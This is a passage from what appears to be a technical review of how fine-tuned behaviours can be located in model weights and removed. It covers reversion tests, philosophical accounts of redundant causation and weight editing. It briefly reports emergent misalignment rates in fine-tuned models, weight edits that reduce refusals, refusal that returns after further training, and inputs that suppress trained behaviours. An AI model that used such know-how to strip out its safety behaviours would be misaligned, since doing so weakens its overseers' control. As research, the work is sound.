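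In Gemma and Llama, most of the difference came from the attention output matrices and MLPs in the last quarter of the layers, acting at the last token. Also transferring the other attention matrices added little, but the receiving model already had attention suited to the task. When Nief and colleagues started from the pretrained model instead, recall also required tuned attention at the actor's name and the last token. The late components are therefore sufficient for recalling the new fact only if the model has already learned how to answer such questions.

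The same two positions mattered when they trained Gemma on 20 real Wikipedia articles about recent films, although each route was weaker by itself. Of the results in this group, these come closest to identifying a location in the weights, but they concern whole matrices across several layers, which contain far more parameters than the sparse masks found in RoBERTa.

#### Stronger training can create a second route

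Loos and Eberle also repeated the German experiment with different learning rates and with full fine-tuning. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 replied in German when the tuned weights were active in only one stage. The last prompt token belongs to the writing stage here.

| Training method and learning rate | Tuned weights for the prompt only (%) | Tuned weights for the answer only (%) |
|---|---|---|
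| LoRA, 0.00001 | 78–97 | about 0 |
| LoRA, 0.0002 | 78–97 | 86 |
| Full fine-tuning, 0.00003 | 21 | 97 |

The range for LoRA covers all the learning rates tested. At the low rate, the tuned processing of the prompt was largely sufficient and necessary. At the high rate it was still sufficient, but the behaviour mostly survived without it. This fits the earlier explanation of redundancy, that training keeps strengthening several parts of a model after one would be enough. Raising the learning rate had more effect than training for longer. With full fine-tuning at a high rate, the behaviour depended almost entirely on the writing stage.

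The results for misalignment were different. After full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, the models gave misaligned answers 5 to 8 per cent of the time. The rate was at most 1 per cent when the tuned weights were active only for the prompt, and at most 2 per cent when they were active only for the answer. Most of the behaviour therefore needed the tuned weights for both the prompt and the answer, although this is less certain than the result for German because the rates are low.

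Nief and colleagues found that training strength had a similar effect when models learned facts. With a learning rate ten times lower, the actor's name and the last token were still the important positions, but each was less effective alone. They also added general text to the training data and turned off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so the learning rate may not be the only cause of the difference.

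## Which part is the cause when several would each have been enough?

Stronger training gave Qwen2.5 two ways of replying in German, and either of two parts of CLIP's update was enough to classify the financial charts. In such cases it is hard to say which part caused the behaviour. Philosophers call this redundant causation, and their main accounts of it differ on whether each part is a cause, neither is, or only the two together are.

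The simplest case has a delta with two parts, A and B, and four hybrids.

| Model | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| base | absent |
| base plus A (tuned minus B) | present |
| base plus B (tuned minus A) | present |
| tuned | present |

### The counterfactual test

Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, which says that A caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without A. The reversion test applies the same rule to the tuned model. Removing either A or B alone leaves the behaviour in place, so neither counts as a cause under the test, even though the whole update clearly caused the behaviour.

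David Lewis, a philosopher who defended counterfactual accounts of causation for most of his career, concedes in *Causation as Influence* (2004) that the simplest version fails when causes are redundant. He distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In preemption, one candidate causes the effect and another would have caused it otherwise. In overdetermination, both candidates have an equal claim to be the cause. Lewis had handled some cases of preemption by tracing a chain of dependence from cause to effect. This doesn't work for overdetermination because the last step in the chain is missing. A's signal depends on A, but the answer doesn't depend on A's signal while B is in place.

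Lewis's later account of causation is based on whether slightly altering the cause would change how the effect happens, and not only whether it happens. Whether something counts as a cause then depends on how finely we describe the effect. Reverting CLIP's value-output (VO) updates on the charts lowered the margin but not the accuracy, so those updates influenced how far the right class scored above the others, but hardly ever which class scored highest.

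### INUS conditions

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, starts from a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby. Mackie calls it an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and Y,

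(A and X) or Y

is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. In the earlier example with four groups, the behaviour appears exactly when the model has a and b, or c and d, so each group is an INUS condition.

With two parts, the formula is "A or B". Each part is sufficient, so it is what Mackie calls "at least" an INUS condition. But A is sufficient only given the base model. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the rest of the network to zero, their grafts failed. Mackie would treat the base model as the causal field, the background against which we look for a cause. If we instead count the base weights as a condition N, the formula becomes "(A and N) or (B and N)", and A is an ordinary INUS condition. Mackie thinks this choice is generally arbitrary, as long as we don't treat the same feature as both background and condition.

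For A to be the cause, Mackie also normally requires every rival sufficient condition to be absent. The tuned model contains both A and B, so each fails this requirement because of the other, and Mackie accepts that neither qualifies. If lightning strikes a barn just as a tramp drops a lit cigarette in the straw, he thinks we would hesitate to say that either one caused the fire. We can say only that at least one of them was needed for the fire. He adds that ordinary usage is unsettled here and that we are free to adopt a rule that counts each as a cause.

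The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed such a rule, the NESS test. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of some sufficient set of conditions that actually held. A is sufficient by itself, so it is a necessary element of the set containing only A and counts as a cause. B counts as a cause for the same reason. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the NESS test with Halpern's own account.

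### Changing the other parts first

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl describe a situation by equations, such as "behaviour = A or B", and let the investigator change other variables before applying the but-for test. The effect must still occur under those changes if the candidate cause keeps its actual value. To test A, we can first restore B to its base values. The behaviour then appears with A and disappears without it, so A is a cause. The same argument shows that B is also a cause.

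This comparison of the base model with the base model plus A is the retention test. Reversion applies the but-for test with the rest of the update in place, and retention applies it with the rest reverted. The Halpern-Pearl definition allows both, and also allows the test with only some of the rest reverted. It therefore identifies all four groups in the earlier example, which were missed both by reverting single groups and by retaining them. For instance, once we revert c, the behaviour depends on a.

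*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposes a stricter version, in which the investigator may hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. B must then stay tuned, so A is no longer a cause by itself. The cause is A and B together, and each is "part of a cause". If weights are the only variables apart from the outcome, holding them at their tuned values changes nothing, so the causes are the smallest sets whose reversion removes the behaviour. One advantage is that the stricter version distinguishes this case from one in which the behaviour needs both parts, where A and B would each be a cause.

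#### Telling preemption from overdetermination

The stricter definition becomes more informative if we include activations among the variables. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But Billy's rock never hit it, and if we hold that fixed, the bottle doesn't break without Suzy's throw. The definition therefore counts her throw as a cause, but not his.

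Suppose part A of the update changes an early layer, part B changes a later component, and the signal from A keeps that component from responding. Reverting A lets the component respond, so the behaviour survives. If we revert A but hold the component's output at its value in the tuned model, the behaviour disappears. This is preemption, and A is a cause by itself while B isn't. If both parts were already contributing in the tuned model, the behaviour would survive even with the component's output held fixed. That would be overdetermination, and A would be only part of a cause. The two runs that measure compensation after a reversion, one normal and one with later outputs held fixed, can therefore also distinguish these cases.

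Whether something counts as a cause still depends on which variables we include. Halpern considers a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. He then adds variables that record whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both. The lightning and the match now each count as a cause, even under the stricter definition, because without either one of them the fire would have started in a different way. Researchers therefore need to say whether they are explaining the model's answer or how it reached that answer.

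Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) object in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* that existing definitions count too many things as causes. If a robot pushes a block across a table, every other object in the room can count as a cause, because it could have been in the way. A delta with millions of entries can have the same problem under the original definition, because some unusual hybrid may put the answer so close to a threshold that almost any small change would alter it. One remedy the paper describes is to call a change necessary only if it alters the outcome in at least a chosen share of situations.

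### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl also defined probabilities for the two claims. Let Y₁ be the outcome the model would give with A tuned, and Y₀ the outcome it would give with A at base values. In the notation used here, the definitions in Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, are:

- probability of necessity: PN = P(Y₀ = absent | A tuned, behaviour present)
- probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y₁ = present | A at base, behaviour absent)
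- probability of both: PNS = P(Y₁ = present and Y₀ = absent).

The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the behaviour would vanish without A, among cases that have both A and the behaviour. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that adding A would produce the behaviour, among cases that have neither.

Suppose parts A and B of a fine-tuning update are each enough to produce the behaviour. A's probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that removing A from a model with both A and the behaviour would remove the behaviour. It is 0 if B is always tuned and 1 if B is always at base values. If separate coin flips decide whether A and B are tuned, half the models with A also have B, so PN is 1/2. A's probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding A to a model with neither A nor the behaviour would produce the behaviour. Any such model must also lack B,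 so adding A always works and PS is 1. When we call A "sufficient but not necessary", we are testing sufficiency with B at base values and necessity with B tuned.

#### Why averages are not enough

In most sciences, nobody can observe Y₁ and Y₀ for the same case. A patient either took the drug or didn't. An experiment gives only the two averages, P(Y₁) and P(Y₀), where each is the probability that the outcome is present. Tian and Pearl show that these averages restrict PNS to the range

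max(0, P(Y₁) − P(Y₀)) ≤ PNS ≤ min(P(Y₁), 1 − P(Y₀)).

With random assignment, dividing by P(Y₁) gives the range for PN. If both averages are 50 per cent, the treatment may have affected nobody, or it may have helped half the patients and harmed the other half, so PN could be anything from 0 to 1. If the treatment never harms anyone (monotonicity), PN equals the lower limit.

On QNLI, the tuned RoBERTa model answered 88.0 per cent of questions correctly and the graft 84.7 per cent. The graft is the tuned model with every change outside the small region reverted, so a correct answer that it loses is one for which those other changes were necessary. From the averages alone, these could be anywhere from 3.8 to 17.4 per cent of the tuned model's correct answers. The figure would be 3.8 per cent under monotonicity, meaning that reverting the changes never corrected a wrong answer. But the tuned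 model was right and the graft wrong on about 7.2 per cent of all questions. The true figure is therefore 7.2 / 88.0, or about 8.2 per cent, more than twice what monotonicity implies.

This calculation is possible because a researcher can run both models on the same question. For subjects where such a comparison isn't possible, *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of the causal structure to narrow the range of possible values for the probability of causation. A deterministic network's causal structure is fully known, so the range shrinks to a single value.

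Some uncertainty returns when a language model chooses its words at random. Suppose a model answers a prompt harmfully 30 per cent of the time with A and 10 per cent without it. For any particular harmful answer given with A, the probability that the model would have answered harmlessly without A is between 2/3 and 1. Using the same random seed in both runs gives a definite result for each answer. But two sampling programs with the same word probabilities can match random numbers to words differently, so the result depends partly on the program. Always choosing the most likely word avoids this problem, but it may change how often the behaviour appears.

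### Dividing the credit

Another approach gives each part a share of the credit instead of naming one cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 victory, each winning vote has responsibility 1. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that this measure broadly matches how people assign responsibility.

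In the two-part case, we must revert B before the behaviour depends on A, so k is 1 and each part's responsibility is 1/2. If the behaviour needed both parts, each would have responsibility 1. Responsibilities don't have to add up to a fixed total, and here their values distinguish the case where either part is enough from the case where both are needed.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, does divide a fixed total. We add the parts to the base model one at a time, record how much each raises the score, and average over every possible order. With two parts, A comes first in half the orders and contributes g(A), its recovery. In the other half it comes second and contributes 1 − g(B), which equals c(A), the cost of reverting it. Its share is therefore

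φ(A) = ½ [g(A) + c(A)].

In the two-part case, A's share is ½ (1 + 0) = ½, and B's is the same. But very different arrangements would also give ½.

| Arrangement | g(A) | c(A) | Shapley value of A | g(A) − c(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either part is enough | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| both parts are needed | 0 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| each part adds half the score | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The Shapley value averages the share of the gain that a part recovers alone, g(A), and the share lost when that part is reverted, c(A), so it doesn't show whether the parts are substitutes or complements. In Liao and colleagues' data, if we split the update into the MLP changes and everything else, the MLP changes have a Shapley value of 0.50 on the financial charts and 0.49 on aircraft. Yet reverting them loses about 2 per cent of the gain on the charts and 29 per cent on aircraft. Reporting the difference g(A) − c(A) as well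 solves this, because readers can calculate g(A) and c(A) from the two numbers.

The Shapley value has an advantage when there are more parts. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes three players, of whom 1 and 3 together, or 2 and 3 together, can change an outcome. All three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs. An equivalent delta shows the behaviour if it has group 3, or both 1 and 2. The Shapley values are 2/3 for group 3 and 1/6 for each of the others, which better reflects that group 3 alone is enough.

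Both measures also depend on how we divide the delta. Suppose A and B are each sufficient, and we split B in two. If each half of B is sufficient, A's Shapley value and responsibility both fall from 1/2 to 1/3. If B needs both halves to work, A's Shapley value rises to 2/3 and its responsibility stays at 1/2. A's weights and their effect are the same in each case, so neither measure is a property of A alone.

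### Can reversion establish a unique mechanism?

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability research often claims more than its experiments establish. They sort claims using Pearl's ladder, which runs from association to the effects of interventions to counterfactuals about a particular case. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. One of their examples is activation patching. If patching a set of components changes the behaviour, then intervening on those components is sufficient to change it, but calling them *the* mechanism would also imply that they are necessary and that no alternative exists.

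The two-part case supports their warning. Adding either A or B produces the behaviour, but an experimenter who tested only A would not learn that B is also enough.

Reverting weights can provide much of the evidence that Joshi and colleagues ask for on necessity. They say that necessity is a counterfactual claim about a specific input, and that testing it requires a model of the system that specifies what stays fixed. A neural network is such a model. To test whether part A of an update was necessary, the researcher restores A's weights to their values before fine-tuning, keeps part B and the input unchanged, and lets the network recompute everything else. Apart from randomness in sampling, the result is exactly what the partly reverted model would have done with that input. Joshi and colleagues leave open when activation patching gives a true counterfactual. Reverting weights largely avoids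 that question, because the partly reverted model computes all its own activations.

But this shows only what would happen if someone restored A's base values after training. If training had never changed A, B might have learned something different. Drake and Eberstadt tried to push a model away from misalignment during training and ended up with more misalignment, which shows how training can respond to interference. To find out what would have happened without any change to A, a researcher would have to freeze A at its base values and repeat the fine-tuning.

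One retention and one reversion are not enough to show that a minimal sufficient set is unique. In the four-group example, {a, b, c} produces the behaviour alone, and reverting it removes the behaviour, yet {c, d} is also sufficient. A stronger test reverts each member of the set separately. Suppose S is sufficient, reverting any single member of S removes the behaviour, and adding more of the delta never removes it. By the earlier rule about reversions, every minimal sufficient set then contains all of S, so S is the only one. Showing this takes one retention, plus one reversion for each member of S.

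The set {a, b, c} fails this test because the behaviour survives when only a is removed. In the two-part case, part A also fails. A sparse mask of several thousand parameters would almost certainly fail, since restoring one parameter rarely changes an answer. The test is more realistic for a few whole components, but passing it shows only that the location is unique for that division of the delta and the inputs tested.

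## Does knowing the location help to edit or remove a behaviour?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found almost no connection between where a fact seemed to be stored in a language model and where editing it worked. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and simple facts such as the city in which a landmark stands. The model had learned these facts in pretraining, but the same question arises when removing a behaviour learned in fine-tuning.

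### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase and colleagues located each fact by causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject of a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower", which made the right answer less likely. They then repeated the noisy run but copied in the internal state at one layer from a run without noise. The tracing effect is how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

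In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found strong tracing effects in the middle-layer MLP blocks and took this as a reason to edit facts there. Their method, ROME, changes one MLP matrix so that the model gives a new answer.

Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, so facts that traced more strongly to that layer were slightly harder to edit there. If tracing were a good guide to where to edit, the correlation would be positive. The choice of layer did affect how well edits worked, but the effect was similar for most facts, wherever tracing had located them.

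They then changed the aim of the edit to make it closer to what tracing does. In one version, the edit had to make the model give the original answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing results helped to predict how well this edit worked, but they explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation than the choice of layer alone.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing are used to answer different questions. Tracing finds a signal that is sufficient to restore an answer, which may have come from weights in earlier layers. Editing tests which weights a researcher can change to make the model give a different answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a new contribution from one layer can outweigh those from the others, even if that layer had little to do with the original fact.

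A successful edit doesn't show that the behaviour was located where the edit was made. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that well-optimised edits to randomly chosen attention heads could work as well as edits to the heads that a localisation method selected.

Location may matter more for how long an edit lasts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues edited only the components that look up facts about a subject, which they found by analysing the mechanism in more detail. These edits held up better against rephrased questions and attempts to retrain the lost facts than edits placed by standard tracing methods. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit worked immediately, so the two results are compatible.

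### Behaviour that returns while the edit stays

Even an edit that works may not last through further training. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained all the models' parameters on ordinary data. Each edit weakened or strengthened one direction in the matrices that write to the residual stream. One edit made the models refuse requests less often, and another made their answers shorter.

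When asked for brief answers, SOLAR-10.7B wrote 126.5 tokens on average before the edit for brevity and 72.1 after it. Supervised training on general instructions then raised the average to 128.2, erasing the edit's effect. Yet this training reversed no more than 0.1 per cent of the change that the edit had made to the matrices along its direction. Three of the other models kept the whole effect after the same training.

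Refusal came back more consistently. Supervised training undid an average of 69 per cent of the refusal edit's effect, although Glass and colleagues estimate that only about 260 of the 262,144 training examples (0.1 per cent) were refusals. The same training barely changed how often unedited models refused. Reinforcement learning on other data undid only 2 per cent of the edit's effect, so how much of the edit lasts depends on the later training.

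The strength of the edited matrices along the edited direction was measured before the edit, after it, and after further training, to see whether that training had reversed the edits themselves. These measurements give a ratio that is 0 if the edit is intact and 1 if the original strength has returned. The average over 20 runs was 0.004, and no run reached 0.02. Runs in which more of the behaviour returned did not have clearly higher ratios.

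These low ratios are less surprising than they look. If d is the edited direction, W an edited matrix and U the change that further training makes to it, then

‖dᵀ(W + U)‖ − ‖dᵀW‖ ≤ ‖dᵀU‖.

The strength along d can therefore grow by at most the size of the new change along d. In the supervised runs that followed the refusal edit, this size averaged about 2 per cent of the original strength. Where the edit had removed the direction completely, training on this scale could have restored only a few per cent of the original strength, regardless of how the behaviour returned.

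Small changes might still have revived some of the old signal. For an input z, the matrix's output along d is dᵀWz, and a change to W that fits the relevant inputs can alter this number even if it does not resemble the original weights. Training changed the weights along the edited direction 2.9 times as much as along a random one, in a pattern almost perpendicular to the original. Glass and colleagues did not test whether the returned behaviour still depends on that direction, or identify the components that now produce it.

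The behaviour still returned without the weights that originally supported it, so at least one other set of weights could produce it. The models could already refuse and write at length before this training, so it may only have had to reconnect an existing ability, perhaps helped by the kind of self-repair seen in other networks.

The edit had removed the behaviour, so the component it took away was necessary in the original model, but after further training it no longer was. Whether a component is necessary depends on the rest of the weights, so further training can change the answer. An edit can still be present in the weights after the behaviour has returned, so Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training.

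### Restoring the weights that changed most

Undoing part of a fine-tuning update can improve a model. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B to answer factual questions without looking anything up. They sorted the training questions by how often the base model completed the fact correctly, and trained a separate model on each group. They then restored the most-changed weights to their base values, a few per cent at a time.

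The table shows accuracy on test questions about the same topics after training on 1,920 examples. The last three columns show models trained on facts that the base model completed correctly 0 per cent, 25 to 50 per cent, and 50 to 75 per cent of the time, respectively.

| Weights restored | Share of total relative change | Never | 25–50% | 50–75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 45.0 | 58.8 | 57.7 |
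| 5% | 82% | 49.9 | 61.1 | 59.7 |
| 20% | 92% | 54.8 | 62.2 | 58.9 |
| 40% | 96–97% | 55.4 | 60.0 | 6.9 |
| 60% | 99% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Restoring a fifth of the weights to their values before fine-tuning improved all three models, by almost 10 points for the one trained on unfamiliar facts. The reverted changes were unnecessary for answering the test questions, and they did harm. Improvement after reverting is the sign of harmful components mentioned earlier.

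Ye and colleagues summarise this as up to 90 per cent of the parameter updates contributing nothing to the model's knowledge. That figure is a share of the summed relative change, not of the number of parameters. They divided each weight's change by its original size, so a weight that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0003 has a relative change of 2, while one that goes from 0.1 to 0.102 moves ten times as far but has a relative change of only 0.02. A fifth of the weights can therefore account for over 90 per cent of the total, largely because many of them started out tiny.

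Restoring more weights to their base-model values eventually destroyed the models' ability to answer questions. With 60 per cent restored, all the models scored close to zero, even though the restored weights held 99 per cent of the relative change. The facts are unlikely to have been lost, since the base model knew many of them and the restored weights are its own. Restoring 60 per cent also gave a score of zero on a separate summarisation task. That score counts words shared with a reference summary, so the partly restored model was hardly writing usable text. If the base model writes normal text, as it presumably does, the partly restored model is worse than both the base and fine-tuned models. Some of the remaining changes seem to work only in combination with the ones that Ye and colleagues had undone.

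Ye and colleagues got a different result when they restored whole layers, four at a time. In models trained on 240 examples, restoring any block of four between layers 4 and 27 changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. Restoring layers 0 to 3 cut accuracy from 55.3 to 9.8 per cent in the model trained on unfamiliar facts, but only from 59.3 to 53.8 per cent in the model trained on facts that the base model completed 25 to 50 per cent of the time. The importance of layers 0 to 3 therefore varied between fine-tunes of the same architecture. The middle layers may still matter as a group, since the test never restored more than four together.

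The improvements also depend on the measure. For the model trained on unfamiliar facts, restoring 20 per cent of the weights slightly lowered accuracy on its training questions, from 16.6 to 15.2 per cent. Some of the changes that hurt its other answers had therefore helped it learn the new facts. A random control would be useful here too, because restoring any fifth of the weights makes the update smaller, and that alone might help an overtrained model.

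### Removing the small components of an update

One can also remove part of an update by direction instead of by weight. In the singular value decomposition used in the CLIP study, the change in a matrix is

Δ = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ,

where sᵢ is the size of the component with read direction vᵢ and write direction uᵢ. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, keep the large components and discard the rest. For a square matrix, their method, DG-Hard, discards every component smaller than about 2.86 times the median. If the median size is 0.01, only components above roughly 0.029 remain.

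The threshold comes from random matrix theory. Abro and Tahir treat the update as a few large components that serve the task, plus random noise that accumulates because each training step uses only a small batch of examples. Nothing in training removes this noise if it doesn't affect the task, but the noise may damage the model's other abilities. The method uses the weights from before and after fine-tuning and needs no data or further training.

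They fine-tuned two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on seven tasks each and tested each of the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered the score by at least 3 points in 30 of the 126 comparisons and raised it by at least 3 points in 55. The table compares DG-Hard with WiSE-FT, which moves all the weights part of the way back to the base model, and FAPM, which removes individual weight changes according to their absolute and relative size.

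| Method | Damage repaired (%) | Improvements on other benchmarks kept (%) | Score on the trained task kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9 | 73.1 | 97.3 |
| WiSE-FT | 76.3 | 55.8 | 97.5 |
| FAPM | 86.9 | −6.2 | 77.8 |

The small components were therefore largely unnecessary for the trained task, and they caused much of the damage elsewhere. The last column somewhat understates how much the task depended on them because, like the figures for the RoBERTa grafts, it gives a share of the tuned score rather than of the gain.

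WiSE-FT repaired nearly as much damage as DG-Hard, and the difference is within the reported uncertainty. Much of the repair may therefore come from weakening the update rather than from the choice of which components to remove. DG-Hard kept more of the improvements on other benchmarks than WiSE-FT did, which is stronger evidence that separating large components from small ones helps.

The small components of an update can contribute to the behaviour it produces. In Drake and Eberstadt's model trained on bad medical advice, the misalignment seemed to be spread over many directions. Someone who wants to preserve or remove such a behaviour cannot safely assume that a few large components contain it.

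### Building necessity in

A developer can control where the changes go during training instead of searching a finished update. In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary supervised fine-tune, then train a mask and the weight changes together. This concentrates the behaviour in a smaller part of the model, which they call a sparse carrier. Every weight outside the carrier returns to its base value.

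The mask works on whole rows and columns of each weight matrix. A weight keeps its change only if the gates for its row and its column are both open, so opening half the rows and half the columns would keep a quarter of the changes. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the loss on the task within a fixed budget:

minimise Σᵢ σ(θᵢ), subject to L(θ, Δ) ≤ ε.

Each θᵢ controls one gate, which is open when θᵢ is above zero, and ε is the highest loss allowed. Δ can change along with the mask, which it could not do in the search for RoBERTa's grafting regions. When a gate closes, the remaining weights can therefore adjust to compensate.

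In the simplest test, Lin and colleagues trained four chat models to answer every instruction with "I don't know", which the base models never did and the models always did after ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows what remained after compression. Sparsity is the share of the mask that is switched off. The last column gives the KL divergence between the ordinarily fine-tuned and compressed models. This measures how much their word probabilities differ, and is zero if the probabilities are identical.

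| Model | Sparsity (%) | "I don't know" answers (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 78.0 | 97.5 | 0.040 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.4 | 99.0 | 0.010 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7 | 100 | 0.002 |
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3 | 100 | 0.389 |

All four carriers preserved the behaviour almost perfectly, though Vicuna's word probabilities differed much more from those of the ordinary fine-tune than the others' did. The carriers take up between 22 and 62 per cent of the mask, far more than a RoBERTa graft. More complex behaviour was harder to compress. When Lin and colleagues trained the same models to write like Shakespeare, sparsity ranged from 30 to 55 per cent and much of the style was lost.

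The size of a carrier also depends partly on how much loss the experimenter allows. On another task, letting the loss rise 10 per cent above its starting level, instead of 0.05 per cent, increased Qwen's sparsity from 72 to 91 per cent but worsened the match to the ordinary fine-tune.

Lin and colleagues also show that a specially optimised input can largely suppress the carrier's effect without changing any weights.

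#### What construction guarantees

Lin and colleagues describe the carrier as necessary "by construction". This is true only because the carrier contains every change that now separates the model from its base, so reverting it gives back the base model. The result is therefore the same as full-update causality, but for a smaller update. It would hold for any mask, however badly chosen, as long as the resulting model showed the behaviour. BitFit has the same property because it trains only the biases, so restoring their original values undoes all the fine-tuning.

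The guarantee covers the carrier as a whole but not its parts, which could still be redundant. To find out, a researcher would have to revert some parts while leaving the rest in place.

A carrier also does not show where ordinary fine-tuning put the behaviour. Lin and colleagues provide good evidence of this from a safety task with the DeepSeek model. Sparsity stalled at 28 to 34 per cent when they trained the mask but kept the original changes fixed, and reached 81 per cent when they trained both together. Most of that compression came from rearranging the update, so the final carrier is largely a product of the second round of training. As with the retrained subsets described earlier, its success shows that the behaviour can fit into those weights.

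One could test the location in the ordinary fine-tune, before compression, by restoring the positions in the carrier's mask to their base values. The behaviour would survive if changes outside the mask were enough to produce it. Those positions would then be necessary only in the compressed model.

A carrier may still be useful to a developer who controls training. Anyone with the base weights can already return the model to its base state, but restoring the carrier does so by changing fewer weights. Separate carriers for separate behaviours could be more valuable, because they might let a developer remove one behaviour and keep the others. That would need its own tests, since two carriers could interact. The guarantee also holds only until someone trains the model again, because further training can change weights outside the carrier and, as with the edits that Glass and colleagues studied,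 produce the same behaviour in another way.

### Models that are sparse from the start

A necessity test is more informative when the rest of the network was also trained and could produce the behaviour by other means. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models from scratch on Python code, forcing most of the weights to be zero throughout training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few input and output connections, which discourages a model from spreading one concept over many components.

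Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss down to 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. They replaced the output of every component outside the circuit with its average over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

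They then ran the opposite test, disabling each circuit's few components and leaving the rest of the network intact. Performance on the task suffered severely, so the circuits were both sufficient and necessary. The rest of the network had learned from the same data, unlike the weights around a sparse carrier, and could have contained a second mechanism for closing strings or counting brackets. The drop in performance shows that it had no adequate replacement.

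The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes, each a single neuron or channel, and 9 connections, which is small enough to describe in full.

1. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.
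3. The copied signal makes the matching closing mark more likely.

This kind of knowledge shows which parts to disable and also helps to predict what a model will do. For example, one model closes a list with one bracket or two depending on a signal for open brackets, averaged over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

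Even these networks contained some duplication. In a few cases, the researchers removed seemingly redundant components by hand and strengthened the remaining ones to compensate. Components can also serve more than one purpose. The main parts of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them, so disabling those parts to remove one behaviour might affect others.

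Unlike the tests on fine-tuning updates, these tests concern whole mechanisms in a finished model, with no base model to compare against, and they replace activations with averages instead of restoring earlier weights. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable systems.

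They have therefore begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned translations between the two models' internal states at each layer. In one test, they found a channel in the sparse model that records which type of quotation mark opened a string. When they changed it from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. So a location found in one model helped to control another, although only for a simple choice in a four-layer network.

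## What evidence supports a claim that a behaviour is localised?

The claim that a behaviour is localised in some part of a fine-tuning update can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence. In the table, S is the chosen subset of the update.

| Claim | Comparison it requires | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This subset can produce the behaviour | base model and base plus S | base plus S behaves like the base model |
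| This subset is needed | tuned model and tuned minus S | the behaviour survives without S |
| Only this subset can produce it | base plus S, then the tuned model minus each member of S in turn, along with a search for other sufficient subsets | a subset that lacks some member of S also produces the behaviour |
| Removing this subset removes the behaviour for good | tuned minus S and the base model, on varied inputs, before and after giving both the same further training | the behaviour survives on some inputs, or comes back more easily than the base model learns it |

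The last comparison includes the base model because further training might teach the behaviour from scratch. If the edited model regains the behaviour much faster than the base model learns it, as happened with refusals in the models that Glass and colleagues retrained, the edit did not remove everything that produced the behaviour.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers who study circuits face the same problem. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes a circuit, usually no more than 5 per cent of a model, as both necessary and sufficient for its task. This reasonably describes what researchers are looking for, but a search may return components that are only necessary or only sufficient.

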